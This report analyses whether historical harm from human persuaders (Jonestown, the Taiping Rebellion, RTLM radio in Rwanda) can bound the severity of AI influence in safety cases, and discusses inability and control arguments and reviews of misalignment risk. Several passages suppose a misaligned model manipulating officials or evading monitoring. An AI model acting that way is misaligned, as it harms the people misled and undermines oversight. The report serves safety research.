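# Using Harm from Human Persuasion to Bound the Severity of AI Influence in Safety Cases

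## What a severity bound is and where a safety case would use one

A severity bound is an upper limit on the harm that one kind of event can do, or an estimate of the chance that an event exceeds some limit. The bound in this report covers AI systems that act on the world only by persuading, deceiving or advising people, and have no weapons, money or legal power of their own. People have talked others into disaster many times, and some of those events have recorded death tolls or financial losses. A safety case could take the worst of these figures, adjust it for the ways an AI differs from a human persuader, and offer the result as evidence that a given model could not cause a catastrophe through influence alone.

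Such evidence would belong in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. No published safety case for an AI model appears to use this kind of bound. The parts of such a bound exist separately in the literature on safety cases, two American state laws, an EU code and the risk policies of AI companies.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

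Safety cases came to AI from older industries, including nuclear energy, aviation and railways. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to AI catastrophes. In this version, a developer writes the case and an evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, judges it. The developer has to show that the probability that its systems will cause a catastrophe during a fixed period of deployment is below some acceptable level (the paper's example is 0.1%).

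Clymer and colleagues sort the available arguments into four types, which they expect developers to move through in order as systems grow more powerful. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system might cause one if left alone, but argues that monitoring and other restrictions would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system is capable of causing a catastrophe, but argues that it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned trust.

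In the standard inability argument, a red team thinks like an attacker and lists the strategies by which users or the model itself could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks that the model would be able to do if it could carry out those strategies. The developer trains the model further on these tasks, for instance on human demonstrations, and it still fails. The argument also requires that this training reliably bring out whatever ability the model has, and that the model stay incapable for as long as it is deployed. Finally, the red team must be roughly as inventive as the users and models it stands in for, which Clymer and colleagues admit could be difficult to justify.

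*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this structure to cyberattacks and shows how to turn a vague claim into one that a test can settle. The top-level objective is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two kinds of step lead down from it. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts, with a side-claim that the parts cover everything. Substitution replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test, with a side-claim that the test resembles the world closely enough.

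The template first separates familiar kinds of cyberattack from novel ones. For the familiar kinds, the developer writes risk models, each with a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who, with the model's help, finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker up. Goemans and colleagues choose the easiest risk models, reasoning that a model that cannot enable the basic scenarios is unlikely to enable the sophisticated ones. The developer then tests for the capability in the risk model with proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant breaks into a practice system. The tests can run automatically, with human oversight, or as experiments that measure how much the model helps a person. The lowest-level claims in the safety case are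 ones such as "the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on a set of vulnerability-discovery tasks", which anyone with access to the model and the tasks can check.

Safety cases treat novel attacks differently, because developers can't write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. Instead, the developer offers evidence of adequate monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case if a new attack appears, and evidence that it would respond effectively. This is much weaker than a failed test.

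### How much rests on limited capability

When Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024, developers relied largely on inability arguments, whether or not they called them that, and they still do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, treats a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as an acceptable risk, on the grounds that it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to severe harm.

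A recent outside review supports the same conclusion. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of its own models. The report's case on misalignment, meaning models that act against what their developers intend, opens with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The evaluation group METR reviewed that part of the report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were limited in what they could do. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods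 would have detected a higher risk.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the finding is consistent with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which a year earlier had also drawn part of its reassurance from the limited capabilities of the model it covered, Claude Opus 4.

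Reassurance of this sort has a short shelf life. In November 2026 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the same generation of models was low, yet found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. So a developer has good reason to look for evidence that will survive the next model. The worst harm that human persuaders have done looks like evidence of that kind, since training a new model does not change it. (The correction for how AI differs from humans is another matter, and will change with every model.)

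### Influence as a gap in the argument

Zvi Mowshowitz notes that one of the eight specific pathways to catastrophe in Anthropic's report is the undermining of decisions within major governments (thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). A model might do this by tampering with data or code, or by giving bad advice to someone who trusts it. The method of the cyber template starts to fail in the second case.

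One difficulty is that a model can cause harm through people who have capabilities it lacks. Suppose a developer shows that a model cannot make a nerve agent, move a large sum of money or order troops anywhere. The model might still persuade a chemist, a banker or a general to do these things, and tests of what it can do alone don't measure what it can get others to do. The developer still has to account for catastrophes in which a human takes the final step, because Clymer and colleagues define a system as causing a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement.

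The proxy tasks are also much worse for influence than for cyber. A practice server closely resembles a real one, so the substitution step in the cyber template is at least plausible. No comparable test exists for mass fear in a country, and no ethics board would approve one. Experiments can measure how far a conversation shifts someone's stated opinion, but estimating a death toll from that shift requires an enormous extrapolation.

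An inability argument works when the model fails, but current models can already change some people's minds about some things. The cyber template's shortcut of testing the easiest scenarios doesn't help either, because it assumes that harm rises with skill, so that failure on the easy scenarios rules out the hard ones. That assumption seems doubtful for persuasion, since a crude rumour in a tense town may do more damage than a brilliant argument in a calm one.

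*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a safety-case framework by Rishane Dassanayake and colleagues, proposes using capability tests to argue that a model is unable to manipulate people. A developer using a severity bound would instead argue that even successful persuasion does not do enough harm to count as a catastrophe.

### The argument in symbols

Write *H* for the worst harm that human persuaders have done in a single event, in deaths or in money. Write *m* for the scale multiplier, the factor that raises or lowers the human figure to allow for how an AI differs from a human persuader. And let *T* be the catastrophe threshold, the number of deaths or amount of loss above which a law or a company policy treats harm as catastrophic. The developer's claim is then

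*m* × *H* < *T*.

Dividing by *H* gives *m* < *T*/*H*, so the limit on *m* depends as much on the choice of threshold as on the historical record. Suppose, for illustration, that *H* is 1,000 deaths. If the threshold is 50 deaths, *m* must be below 0.05, so the developer must show that the model could do less than a twentieth of the damage of the worst human persuader on record. If the threshold is 2,000 deaths, *m* can be anything below 2. A model exactly as dangerous as that persuader would stay under the second threshold but exceed the first by a factor of 20.

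A cautious developer would also leave a safety margin between the estimate and the limit to cover error. With a margin of *s*, the requirement becomes *m* × *H* < *T*/*s*. In the example with a threshold of 2,000, a tenfold margin lowers the largest permissible *m* from 2 to 0.2.

The formula leaves open what *H* is supposed to be. Reading *m* × *H* as a figure that harm will never exceed makes it a severity ceiling. That is a very strong claim, because one larger event refutes it, and a record contains only what has happened so far. Some ceilings are safe to claim, but they are too far above any threshold in use to help the developer. For example, a fraud cannot take more money than its victims can obtain, and a massacre cannot kill more people than are alive.

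A tail estimate asks for less. It gives the probability that an event exceeds a certain size, including sizes at or beyond the edge of the record. If *X* is the harm from a persuasion-driven event of the human kind, and the AI version does *m* times as much, then

P(*mX* > *T*) = P(*X* > *T*/*m*).

If such events arrive independently at an average rate of *λ* per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a deployment lasting *w* years is 1 − exp(−*λw* × P(*X* > *T*/*m*)). When this chance is small, it is roughly *λw* × P(*X* > *T*/*m*).

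In another invented example, one event occurs every five years and the deployment lasts one year. Under the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues use as their example, the developer has to show that no more than one event in 200 would be large enough to exceed the threshold. A record of a few dozen events is too small to show this directly, so someone has to extrapolate from it. The assumed rate may also be too low, because AI-driven attempts could be more frequent than human ones have been.

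The two readings, a ceiling and a tail estimate, fit into a safety case at different places. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system *cannot* cause the outcome, and only a ceiling supports that claim. The safety case as a whole, as Clymer and colleagues define it, needs to establish only a sufficiently low probability, and they allow developers to assign probabilities to individual claims and combine them. A tail estimate could serve as the probability for the claim about influence. This would make the uncertainty explicit, but strictly speaking the argument would no longer be an inability argument.

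Goemans and colleagues would probably resist either reading. They chose a qualitative threshold ("no unacceptable risk") for their cyber template, even though tests for cyber are comparatively good. They did so because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate quantitative thresholds for frontier AI, and that tying test results to a number would suggest more rigour than the field has.

### What counts as a catastrophe

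Published values of *T* differ widely. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, sets one threshold for deaths and injuries and another for monetary damage. New York's RAISE Act does the same. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 had a threshold of 100 people, but later amendments matched its definition to California's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets a much higher threshold.

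| Text | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | "more than one billion dollars" in damage to, or loss of, property |
| RAISE Act as amended, "catastrophic risk" | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | more than one billion dollars |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" |
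| Clymer and colleagues, example of a catastrophe | "thousands of deaths" | "billions of dollars in damages" |

All but the last of these count the badly injured as well as the dead. Historical tolls often include only deaths, so comparing them with these figures understates the harm in the developer's favor. The state laws also use the test of whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm, which is looser than requiring the model to cause all of it.

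The thresholds give clear numbers, but it is less clear whether they apply to harm done through persuasion. SB 53 requires the harm to arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The law expressly includes theft by false pretense, so an autonomous model that swindled people out of more than a billion dollars in one scheme would seem to be covered, even if it used only persuasion.

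Deaths are harder to classify. A model that talked someone into killing might fall under the murder clause, depending on how a court treated its role. A model that convinced a health minister to withhold a working medicine probably would not, however many people died. A propaganda campaign run by people fails the oversight condition, so it is covered only if it qualifies another way. New York's amended definition follows the same list and has the same gaps.

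OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no such list, so in principle deaths caused by persuasion count towards it. But OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its framework. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion as a risk category. The April 2025 version dropped it and left it to other policies, such as the limits on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning. A developer could still show that *m* × *H* is below OpenAI's threshold, but the framework does not require this.

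### Where past harm already enters official practice

Google's framework treats manipulation as a severe risk. A model reaches its "Harmful manipulation level 1" threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and so cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google labels the threshold exploratory and describes the research behind it as nascent. It gives no number for "severe", so there is no *T* to put into the inequality. The threshold also covers only harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI, whereas *H* is the whole toll of an event. A developer would have to subtract the harm human persuaders would have caused anyway, and could not get that figure from a historical record alone.

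One phrase in the same framework comes close to the idea of a historical bound. When Google judges whether its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, it may consider "the historical incidence and severity of related events". Google's example is narrower than this phrase. It is data on how likely people are to attempt misuse of models at the relevant capability level, and a high likelihood calls for stronger safeguards. Google also makes this judgment only after a model has reached a threshold, when the inability argument has already failed. So Google's safety cases use history to decide how strong the safeguards must be. The wording doesn't rule out evidence from human persuaders, but nothing suggests that anyone at Google had it in mind.

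The EU's Code of Practice is more explicit about method. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can voluntarily follow it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This definition covers the case of the misled health minister, which the state laws do not seem to cover.

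Signatories could use a severity bound under several of the Code's measures. Measure 3.1 has them gather information that does not depend on any particular model, and its example methods include "reviewing and analysing historical incident data and incident databases". The Code does not specify whether the incidents have to involve AI. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimate may be a qualitative score, but it may also be a matrix that sets a percentage range against a range of damage in euros, which is close to what a tail estimate would produce. Measure 4.1 then requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out all that a model can do, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people get around. Most of these would increase *m* or the uncertainty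 about it.

Measure 4.1 also limits how a provider could use the argument. For each of the four named risks, signatories must define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Risk estimates may supplement these capabilities but not replace them. Signatories may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks outside the four. A provider that gave the Commission a calculation showing *m* × *H* safely below some threshold would therefore still need a capability test for manipulation, and would still face the difficulties of such tests.

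## Jonestown, the Taiping Rebellion and the choice of which events count

Estimating *H*, the worst harm that human persuaders have done in one event, requires choosing a reference class, which is the set of past events taken as comparable to the one under study. This choice can change the estimate by a factor of more than 200,000.

Two events sit near the ends of that range. At Jonestown, in Guyana, 918 people died on one day in 1978 after a religious leader, Jim Jones, called on his followers to take poison. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864, killed about 20 million people by the lower estimates and grew out of one preacher's claim to be the younger brother of Jesus. Both are persuasion-driven in the loose sense that the harm happened because someone talked people into acting. They differ in the material means (weapons, money, soldiers or legal power) the persuader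 had acquired by the time most of the victims died.

### The count at Jonestown

The Jonestown death toll is unusually exact for a mass death. *How many people died on November 18?*, a page on the reference site Alternative Considerations of Jonestown and Peoples Temple, lists 909 deaths in the settlement, 907 from cyanide and two from gunshot wounds. Gunmen killed another five people at the nearby Port Kaituma airstrip, including Leo Ryan, a visiting US congressman. The other four died in Georgetown, at the local headquarters of Jones's church, the Peoples Temple. A member there killed her two young children, and then she and her older daughter killed each other.

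The Guyanese army first reported 408 dead at Jonestown. The officer in charge had based his estimate of 400 on a report that searchers had found 400 passports. The low figure stood for four days because nobody could count the bodies accurately until crews began to remove them, according to *What is the explanation for the changing body count in Jonestown*. Anyone who added Jonestown to a list of disasters that week would have recorded less than half of the deaths.

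The remaining disagreements are mostly about which deaths to count. According to *Why are there differences in the final death toll*, 909 people died at the settlement, 914 is the number of Temple members who died anywhere in Guyana, and 918 adds Ryan and three members of his party. The highest and lowest figures differ by about 1%.

### Consent, guards and needles

It is hard to say how many of the 918 died because of persuasion. *How many children and minors died in Jonestown?* lists 304 people under 18, of whom 150 were ten or younger. Eyewitnesses told the Guyanese inquest that the deaths began when parents used syringes without needles to squirt poisoned fruit punch down their babies' throats (*What is the explanation for the syringes found at Jonestown* summarises their accounts). Any persuasion by Jones that evening worked on the adults. Without the minors, the toll is 614, which still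 overcounts deaths from persuasion because it includes the five people shot at the airstrip.

Many of the adults may have had little choice either. Tim Carter, who lived at Jonestown and escaped on the last day, writes in *Murder or Suicide* that armed guards surrounded the pavilion where the members had gathered. He adds that witnesses saw guards or staff pull people from their seats and either make them drink or inject them. According to *Did the armed guards in Jonestown also die?*, all the guards died too, but nobody has established who or how many they were.

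That last fact makes the coercion hard to interpret. The sociologist John R. Hall, whom the site quotes in *Should the deaths in Jonestown be considered as suicides or murders?*, sees at least implicit coercion in the presence of the guards. But he also points out that the guards took the poison themselves, that only one woman argued against the plan at any length, and that nobody rushed up to tip over the vat.

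The evidence for forced injection is real but weaker than many retellings suggest. The high figures come from Leslie Mootoo, the Guyanese government's pathologist. Rebecca Moore, a scholar of religion whose sister Annie died at Jonestown, reviewed the records in *The Forensic Investigation of Jonestown Conducted by Dr. Leslie Mootoo*. She found that Mootoo had one full day at the site and tested fewer than 70 bodies. Yet his count of injected victims grew over time, from at least 70 in December 1978 press reports that probably came from him to 187 in a magazine interview years later. He did not mention injections in his testimony at the inquest, though a letter of his mentioned needle marks on "several" of 39 bodies.

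Some of the marks may also have been made after death. A reporter at the scene wrote that the authorities had sent in a doctor to puncture bodies that were bloating in the heat. Moore still accepts, based on eyewitnesses and photographs of needles, that some people probably died by forced injection. Carter says he saw at least two dozen bodies with abscesses from needles in one small area. The true number could be from a few dozen to well over a hundred, and the evidence that might have narrowed that range is gone.

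All of this affects estimates of how many people died willingly. In *Murder vs. Suicide*, Josef Dieckman, another contributor to the site, starts with 913 dead at Jonestown and the airstrip and removes 279 minors and 162 people aged 65 or over, which leaves 472. He halves that number to exclude people who believed Jones's claim that soldiers were coming to torture and shoot them. He then removes 35% of the remaining 236 as victims of injection, because Mootoo had reported needle marks on 70 of about 200 bodies. Finally, he halves the remaining 154 to exclude people who thought it was another loyalty test, feared punishment or had just watched their children die, which leaves about 75.

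Both halvings are guesses, and the 35% comes from Mootoo's unreliable count. The figure of 279 minors also looks slightly low. It is the site's total for those aged 16 or younger, so Dieckman may have left out the 17-year-olds. Carter uses a similar method and gets a similar result of 829 murders and 84 suicides. He miscalculates three quarters of 361 as 278 instead of 271, and correcting this gives about 91 suicides. Mootoo told a newspaper that no more than 200 people had died voluntarily. The inquest jury found that all but two people had been murdered.

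A more basic problem with using these consent figures for a severity bound is that Dieckman and Carter both leave out people who drank the poison because they believed Jones's lies. That is reasonable for deciding whether Jones was a murderer, which is their question. But the bound has to cover deception as well as honest persuasion, so it should count someone who died because of a false story about approaching soldiers. Adding back Dieckman's 236 believers raises his figure from 75 to about 310.

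The toll at Jonestown is 918 if all deaths count, 614 if only adult deaths count, and about 75 if only deaths by free consent count. Historians are unlikely to revise the first two figures by more than a few deaths. The third, which would help a developer most, could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

### Reach, compliance and lethality

A simple breakdown helps to show what held the toll where it was. Write

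deaths = *R* × *c* × *k*,

where *R* is the number of people reached, *c* is the fraction of them who complied, and *k* is the number of deaths per person who complied. This is bookkeeping, not a theory of persuasion, but the three numbers have very different limits.

Only seven of the people in Jonestown when the deaths began survived, according to *Were there any eyewitnesses to the deaths in Jonestown?* (2017). Since 909 died, 916 people were present. If we count everyone present as reached and every death as compliance, then *R* is 916, *c* is 0.99 and *k* is 1.

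If only adults count as reached, *R* falls to roughly 610. Almost all of them died, so *c* is still about 0.99, but *k* rises to 1.5 because one child died for every two adults. If Dieckman is right that only about 75 people were truly willing, *c* falls to 0.12. If those 75 also forced the others, using the guns, the syringes and the vat, *k* is about 12.

All three versions multiply out to 909 deaths, but they describe quite different events. In the first, Jones persuaded nearly everyone and needed little force, while in the last he persuaded a small minority, who killed the rest. We can't tell from the historical record which is closer to the truth, and the difference matters because it may be much easier for an AI to persuade 75 people than 900.

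Carter's evidence favours the smaller number. In September 1977, Jones twice asked the roughly 700 people in Jonestown who wanted to commit "revolutionary suicide". Two said yes on the first day and three on the next. Of the about 300 full-time members who were away from Jonestown on the day of the deaths, only two killed themselves. All of these rates are below 1%. The comparison with the deaths at Jonestown is imperfect, because the absent members missed the final meeting and the people asked in 1977 could have changed their minds over the following year. But the rates suggest that Jones's words were much less deadly on their own than when combined with guards, poison and a remote jungle settlement.

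The size of the settlement capped the number of deaths, however one splits up *c* and *k*. At most 916 people could have died there, and 909 did. Three of the seven survivors were not asked to drink, because the leadership had sent them off with money and letters for the Soviet embassy. Of the other 913 people, 909 died. The Temple had few other people within reach. *Who Survived the Jonestown Tragedy?* (McGehee, 2008) lists 87 members who were in Guyana that day and survived. If all of them had died too, the total toll in Guyana would have been 1,005.

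The death toll of 918 mainly reflects how many people lived at Jonestown, so it doesn't show that human persuasion can cause at most about a thousand deaths. A settlement of 10,000 would not necessarily have lost 9,900 people, since a larger place might have been harder to isolate and guard. But the event gives no information about what would have happened with a larger *R*, so a developer can't justify using its death toll as a severity ceiling.

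### From a failed examination to a state

The Taiping movement had no such limit. Hong Xiuquan, a villager from Guangdong in southern China, failed the imperial civil service examination for the fourth time in 1843. He then read some Christian pamphlets that seemed to him to explain visions he had had after an earlier failure, and concluded that he was the younger brother of Jesus, with a mission to rid the world of demons. A follower founded the God Worshipping Society around these claims, and it grew in neighbouring Guangxi, partly by suppressing bandits. Local officials began to persecute it. By January 1851 the society had an army of 10,000. It routed the government troops stationed nearby, and Hong declared a Heavenly Kingdom the same month. The army had about 500,000 soldiers in 1852 and captured Nanjing in March 1853. The city became the capital of a state that ruled nearly 30 million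 people at its peak and had its own arms factories and a small river navy. Troops loyal to the ruling Qing dynasty retook Nanjing in 1864.

### Estimating the Taiping dead

Nobody counted the dead of the Taiping Rebellion, and published estimates differ by more than a factor of three. Macmillan's *Internal Problems*, a chapter of a college textbook, gives some 20 million. The Association for Asian Studies' *The Late Qing Empire in Global History* gives 25 to 40 million. *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018), an economic study republished on the website Naked Capitalism, gives 70 million, citing a 2001 work by Cao. China had a little over 400 million people in 1850, so the estimates range from about 5% to 17% of the population.

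China had no reliable census at the time, and the war destroyed most of the Taiping state's records. When data are this poor, demographers often estimate the death toll by subtraction, which Gaddy and Gargiulo (2025), in *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?*, call the growth rate discontinuity method. Demographers project a population figure from before the crisis forward at an assumed growth rate, and project a figure from afterwards backward. The gap between the two projections is the estimated toll. Well-known figures for the Black Death, the 1918 influenza pandemic and the Rwandan genocide come from this method.

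The estimated toll is sensitive to small changes in the assumed growth rate and starting population. A population of 400 million in 1850 would have reached 429 million by 1864 at a growth rate of 0.5% a year, and 411 million at 0.2%. (Both rates are invented for illustration.) Nobody knows the true rate to within a few tenths of a percent, yet the choice between these two changes the toll by almost 18 million, nearly as much as the entire lowest estimate. An error of 5% in the starting population would raise or lower the toll by another 20 million.

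Subtraction also doesn't distinguish deaths from births that never happened. Some analysts estimate 30 million of these missing births in addition to the 70 million dead. When applied province by province, the method can't distinguish people who died from people who fled, and about 30 million fled the conquered regions. Gaddy and Gargiulo conclude from simulations that the method needs more precise inputs than are usually available in crises. They argue that where the data are poor, the results are too sensitive to assumptions to be informative. If so, we can conclude little more from a figure such as 70 million than that the toll was enormous.

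Taiping soldiers killed only a minority of these people. History Answers' *How many died in the Chinese Taiping Rebellion* attributes much of the mortality to disease and famine. Some armies lost half their men to disease, probably cholera, and most lost between a fifth and a quarter. Qing troops also killed many people. History Answers reports that more than 100,000 people died in three days when they stormed Nanjing in 1864, roughly the number of enemy casualties the victorious general claimed.

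The attributable share is the fraction of this harm that would not have happened without Hong's preaching. Even if that share is tiny, the toll is very large, since one percent of the lowest estimate is 200,000 deaths, more than 200 times the toll at Jonestown.

The breakdown into reach, compliance and lethality shows where the difference comes from. In January 1851, when the Taiping movement was just becoming a state, about 10,000 people had taken up arms for it. Dividing 20 million deaths by that number gives a *k* of 2,000 for each of those early followers, compared with between 1 and 12 at Jonestown. Hong was perhaps ten times as successful as Jones at recruiting people before he had a state. The rest of the difference comes from what an army and a government can do, and from the famine, epidemics and reprisals that follow a war.

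### Armies, offices and the boundary of the class

A developer must therefore decide whether an event still counts after the persuader has acquired material means. The table gives the largest scale multiplier *m* that each choice allows. The threshold of 50 deaths roughly matches the two state laws, and the threshold of 2,000 deaths is a proxy for the one in OpenAI's framework.

| Event and rule | *H* (deaths) | Largest *m*, threshold 50 | Largest *m*, threshold 2,000 |
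|---|---|---|---|
| Jonestown, free consent only | 75 | 0.67 | 27 |
| Jonestown, adults only | 614 | 0.08 | 3.3 |
| Jonestown, all deaths | 918 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| Taiping, low estimate | 20 million | 0.0000025 | 0.0001 |
| Taiping, high estimate | 70 million | 0.0000007 | 0.00003 |

If the class of events includes the Taiping Rebellion, the argument is useless. The developer would have to show that a model could not do even a ten-thousandth of the damage that Hong did, and a developer who could show that directly would not need the historical death toll. Better demography would not help, because even the low estimate of deaths is far too high for the argument to work.

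Excluding the Taiping Rebellion would keep *H* near 1,000 and give the argument at least a chance of working for the higher threshold. But a rule that excludes such events would leave out the main way persuasion kills on a large scale, which is by leading other people to provide weapons and territory. Most of the rebellion's deaths came after Hong had been given both. The bound concerns systems that have only words, which is a reason to exclude the rebellion, since Hong had more than words by 1853. However, he started with only words, as the model would.

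The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Jones had armed guards and a vat of cyanide, which are material means by any ordinary definition. Someone who excludes Hong because of his soldiers should probably exclude most of the deaths at Jonestown because of the guards, and is then left with something like Dieckman's 75. A developer could draw the line between a few guards and an army, but would need a reason other than that it gives a convenient number.

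Word choice can also draw the line without anyone noticing. In an online exchange about AI and persuasion, the blogger nostalgebraist doubted that anyone could be much better at creating cults than the best cult leaders in history. On this view, an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but probably not a "super-Hubbard" who could win over people who normally dislike cults. Scott Alexander, another blogger, replied that the burden of proof lies with whoever thinks a quantity stops at the most extreme value observed so far. For example, an ancient Athenian who had never felt anything colder than about 40°F would have been wrong to think that nothing could be colder. He also suggested that we just stop using the term "cult leader" above Hubbard's level. He placed Hitler one level up, as someone who joined a party of 55 members and went from nothing to dictator in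 about ten years.

Alexander's point about the label seems right, and Hong is an even clearer example than Hitler. In 1850 Hong led what most people today would call a cult, and by the end of January 1851 he was a king. A list of disasters caused by cults would include Jonestown but leave out the Taiping Rebellion. Its highest death toll would be below 1,000 because the most successful leaders would no longer be classed as cult leaders.

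The example of Hitler is weaker evidence about persuasion itself. Alexander cites an estimated 90% approval rating among Germans during the war, but by then Hitler also had a secret police and control of the press. His career shows that a persuader can do far more *harm* than Hubbard did, but it does not settle whether anyone can be far more skilled. Nostalgebraist could be right that the best human persuaders are close to the limit of persuasive skill, but that would not give a developer a ceiling on deaths, because *k* depends on what the persuaded people control.

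A developer might try to avoid the dilemma by counting every event, but including only the harm done before the persuader acquires serious material means. The Taiping Rebellion would then contribute only the deaths before about January 1851, a tiny part of the total. *H* would stay small, and the developer would not have to pretend that the war had nothing to do with preaching.

The drawback is that another part of the safety case has to take over at the point where harm stops being counted, by claiming that the model could not use persuasion to gain control of soldiers, money or a government office. Supporting that claim would take a rate rather than a death toll, such as the proportion of preachers with a few thousand followers who ended up with an army. That rate is hard to estimate because most of the preachers who never got an army left no trace in the historical record.

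## Hate radio in Rwanda and the share of the killing it caused

A developer who doesn't want to throw out every event with an army in it has another option, which is to keep the event and count only the part of its toll that persuasion caused. Write *D* for the number of people who died and *D*₀ for the number who would have died without the persuasion. The attributable share is then

*a* = (*D* − *D*₀) / *D*,

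and the event supplies *H* = *a* × *D*. Historians can estimate *D*. Nobody can observe *D*₀, because it belongs to a history that did not happen, so someone has to infer it by comparing places that the persuasion reached with places that it missed.

Such a comparison exists for the Rwandan genocide of 1994, though not for the Taiping Rebellion. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated that a single radio station caused about 10% of the participation in the violence. This is probably the best measurement of mass persuasion to violence, but it is still hard to convert into a number of deaths.

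### The station and the hills

On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government within days. Over roughly the next 100 days, soldiers, militias and several hundred thousand civilians killed most of the country's Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, was Rwanda's most popular station. Its presenters called Tutsi cockroaches, urged listeners to exterminate them, and made clear that the new government would not punish anyone for joining the killing.

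Simply comparing villages with and without reception would be misleading, because villages near a transmitter also differed from the rest in ways unrelated to radio. The founders put their main transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the north-west, where the hardliners had their political base and few Tutsi lived, and a smaller one in the capital, Kigali.

Yanagizawa-Drott's solution relied on Rwanda's terrain. FM signals travel roughly in straight lines, so a hill between a village and the transmitter can block them. He used engineering software to predict reception for every 90-metre square of the country, then calculated the share of each village's area that could pick up RTLM, which averaged only about 19%. He controlled for each village's distance to the transmitter, altitude and ruggedness, and compared villages only with others in the same commune, the next administrative unit up. The remaining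 variation depends mostly on whether a hilltop happens to block the signal, which is close to chance. He found no significant relationship between this variation and population, roads, distance to towns or the other village features he tested.

To measure violence he used prosecutions in the gacaca courts, the community courts that tried genocide suspects. The data covered 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages and two categories of crime. He calls the first "militia violence", though it also includes planners and local leaders. The second, "individual violence", covers ordinary civilians who belonged to no armed group. The regression was

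log(*h*) = *βr* + controls + commune effect + error,

where *h* is the number of people prosecuted in a village and *r* is the share of the village with reception. For all violence together, *β* came out between 0.48 and 0.53. Because *h* is in logarithms, this means that a village with full reception had 62% to 69% more defendants than a similar village with none. Few villages had full reception, and a more typical difference in reception (one standard deviation) raised participation by 12% to 13%.

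Two further tests make the result less likely to be an accident of the data. The state station, Radio Rwanda, was much less extreme, and its reception had no detectable effect on prosecutions, so radio as such was not the cause. In a household survey from 1999 and 2000, mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, mostly sons. The survey couldn't separate murder from other deaths, but unlike the prosecution data, it didn't depend on the courts.

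To get a national figure, Yanagizawa-Drott used the estimated coefficients to predict how many people would have taken part if no village had had reception, then subtracted that prediction from the actual number of defendants.

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia, direct effect only | 77,269 | 5,958 | 7.7% |
| Militia, with spillovers | 77,269 | 22,428 | 29.0% |
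| Individual | 432,557 | 28,317 | 6.5% |
| Total, with spillovers | 509,826 | 50,715 | 9.9% |

The total has a standard deviation of about 21,000 people, so two standard deviations either way gives a range of about 8,000 to 93,000 perpetrators, or 1.6% to 18%.

### Recruits who lived out of range

Most of RTLM's effect on militia violence came from reception in nearby villages. More people in a village joined militia violence when more of the population within 10 kilometres could receive RTLM, regardless of reception in the village itself. This effect disappeared beyond 10 kilometres, and there was no clear effect of this kind on individual violence.

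The coefficient on neighbours' reception was about four times the one on a village's own reception (2.04 against 0.505). But the villages around a village had about twenty times its population (about 96,600 people, against an average of about 4,850), so each potential listener nearby had about a fifth of the effect of one in the village itself.

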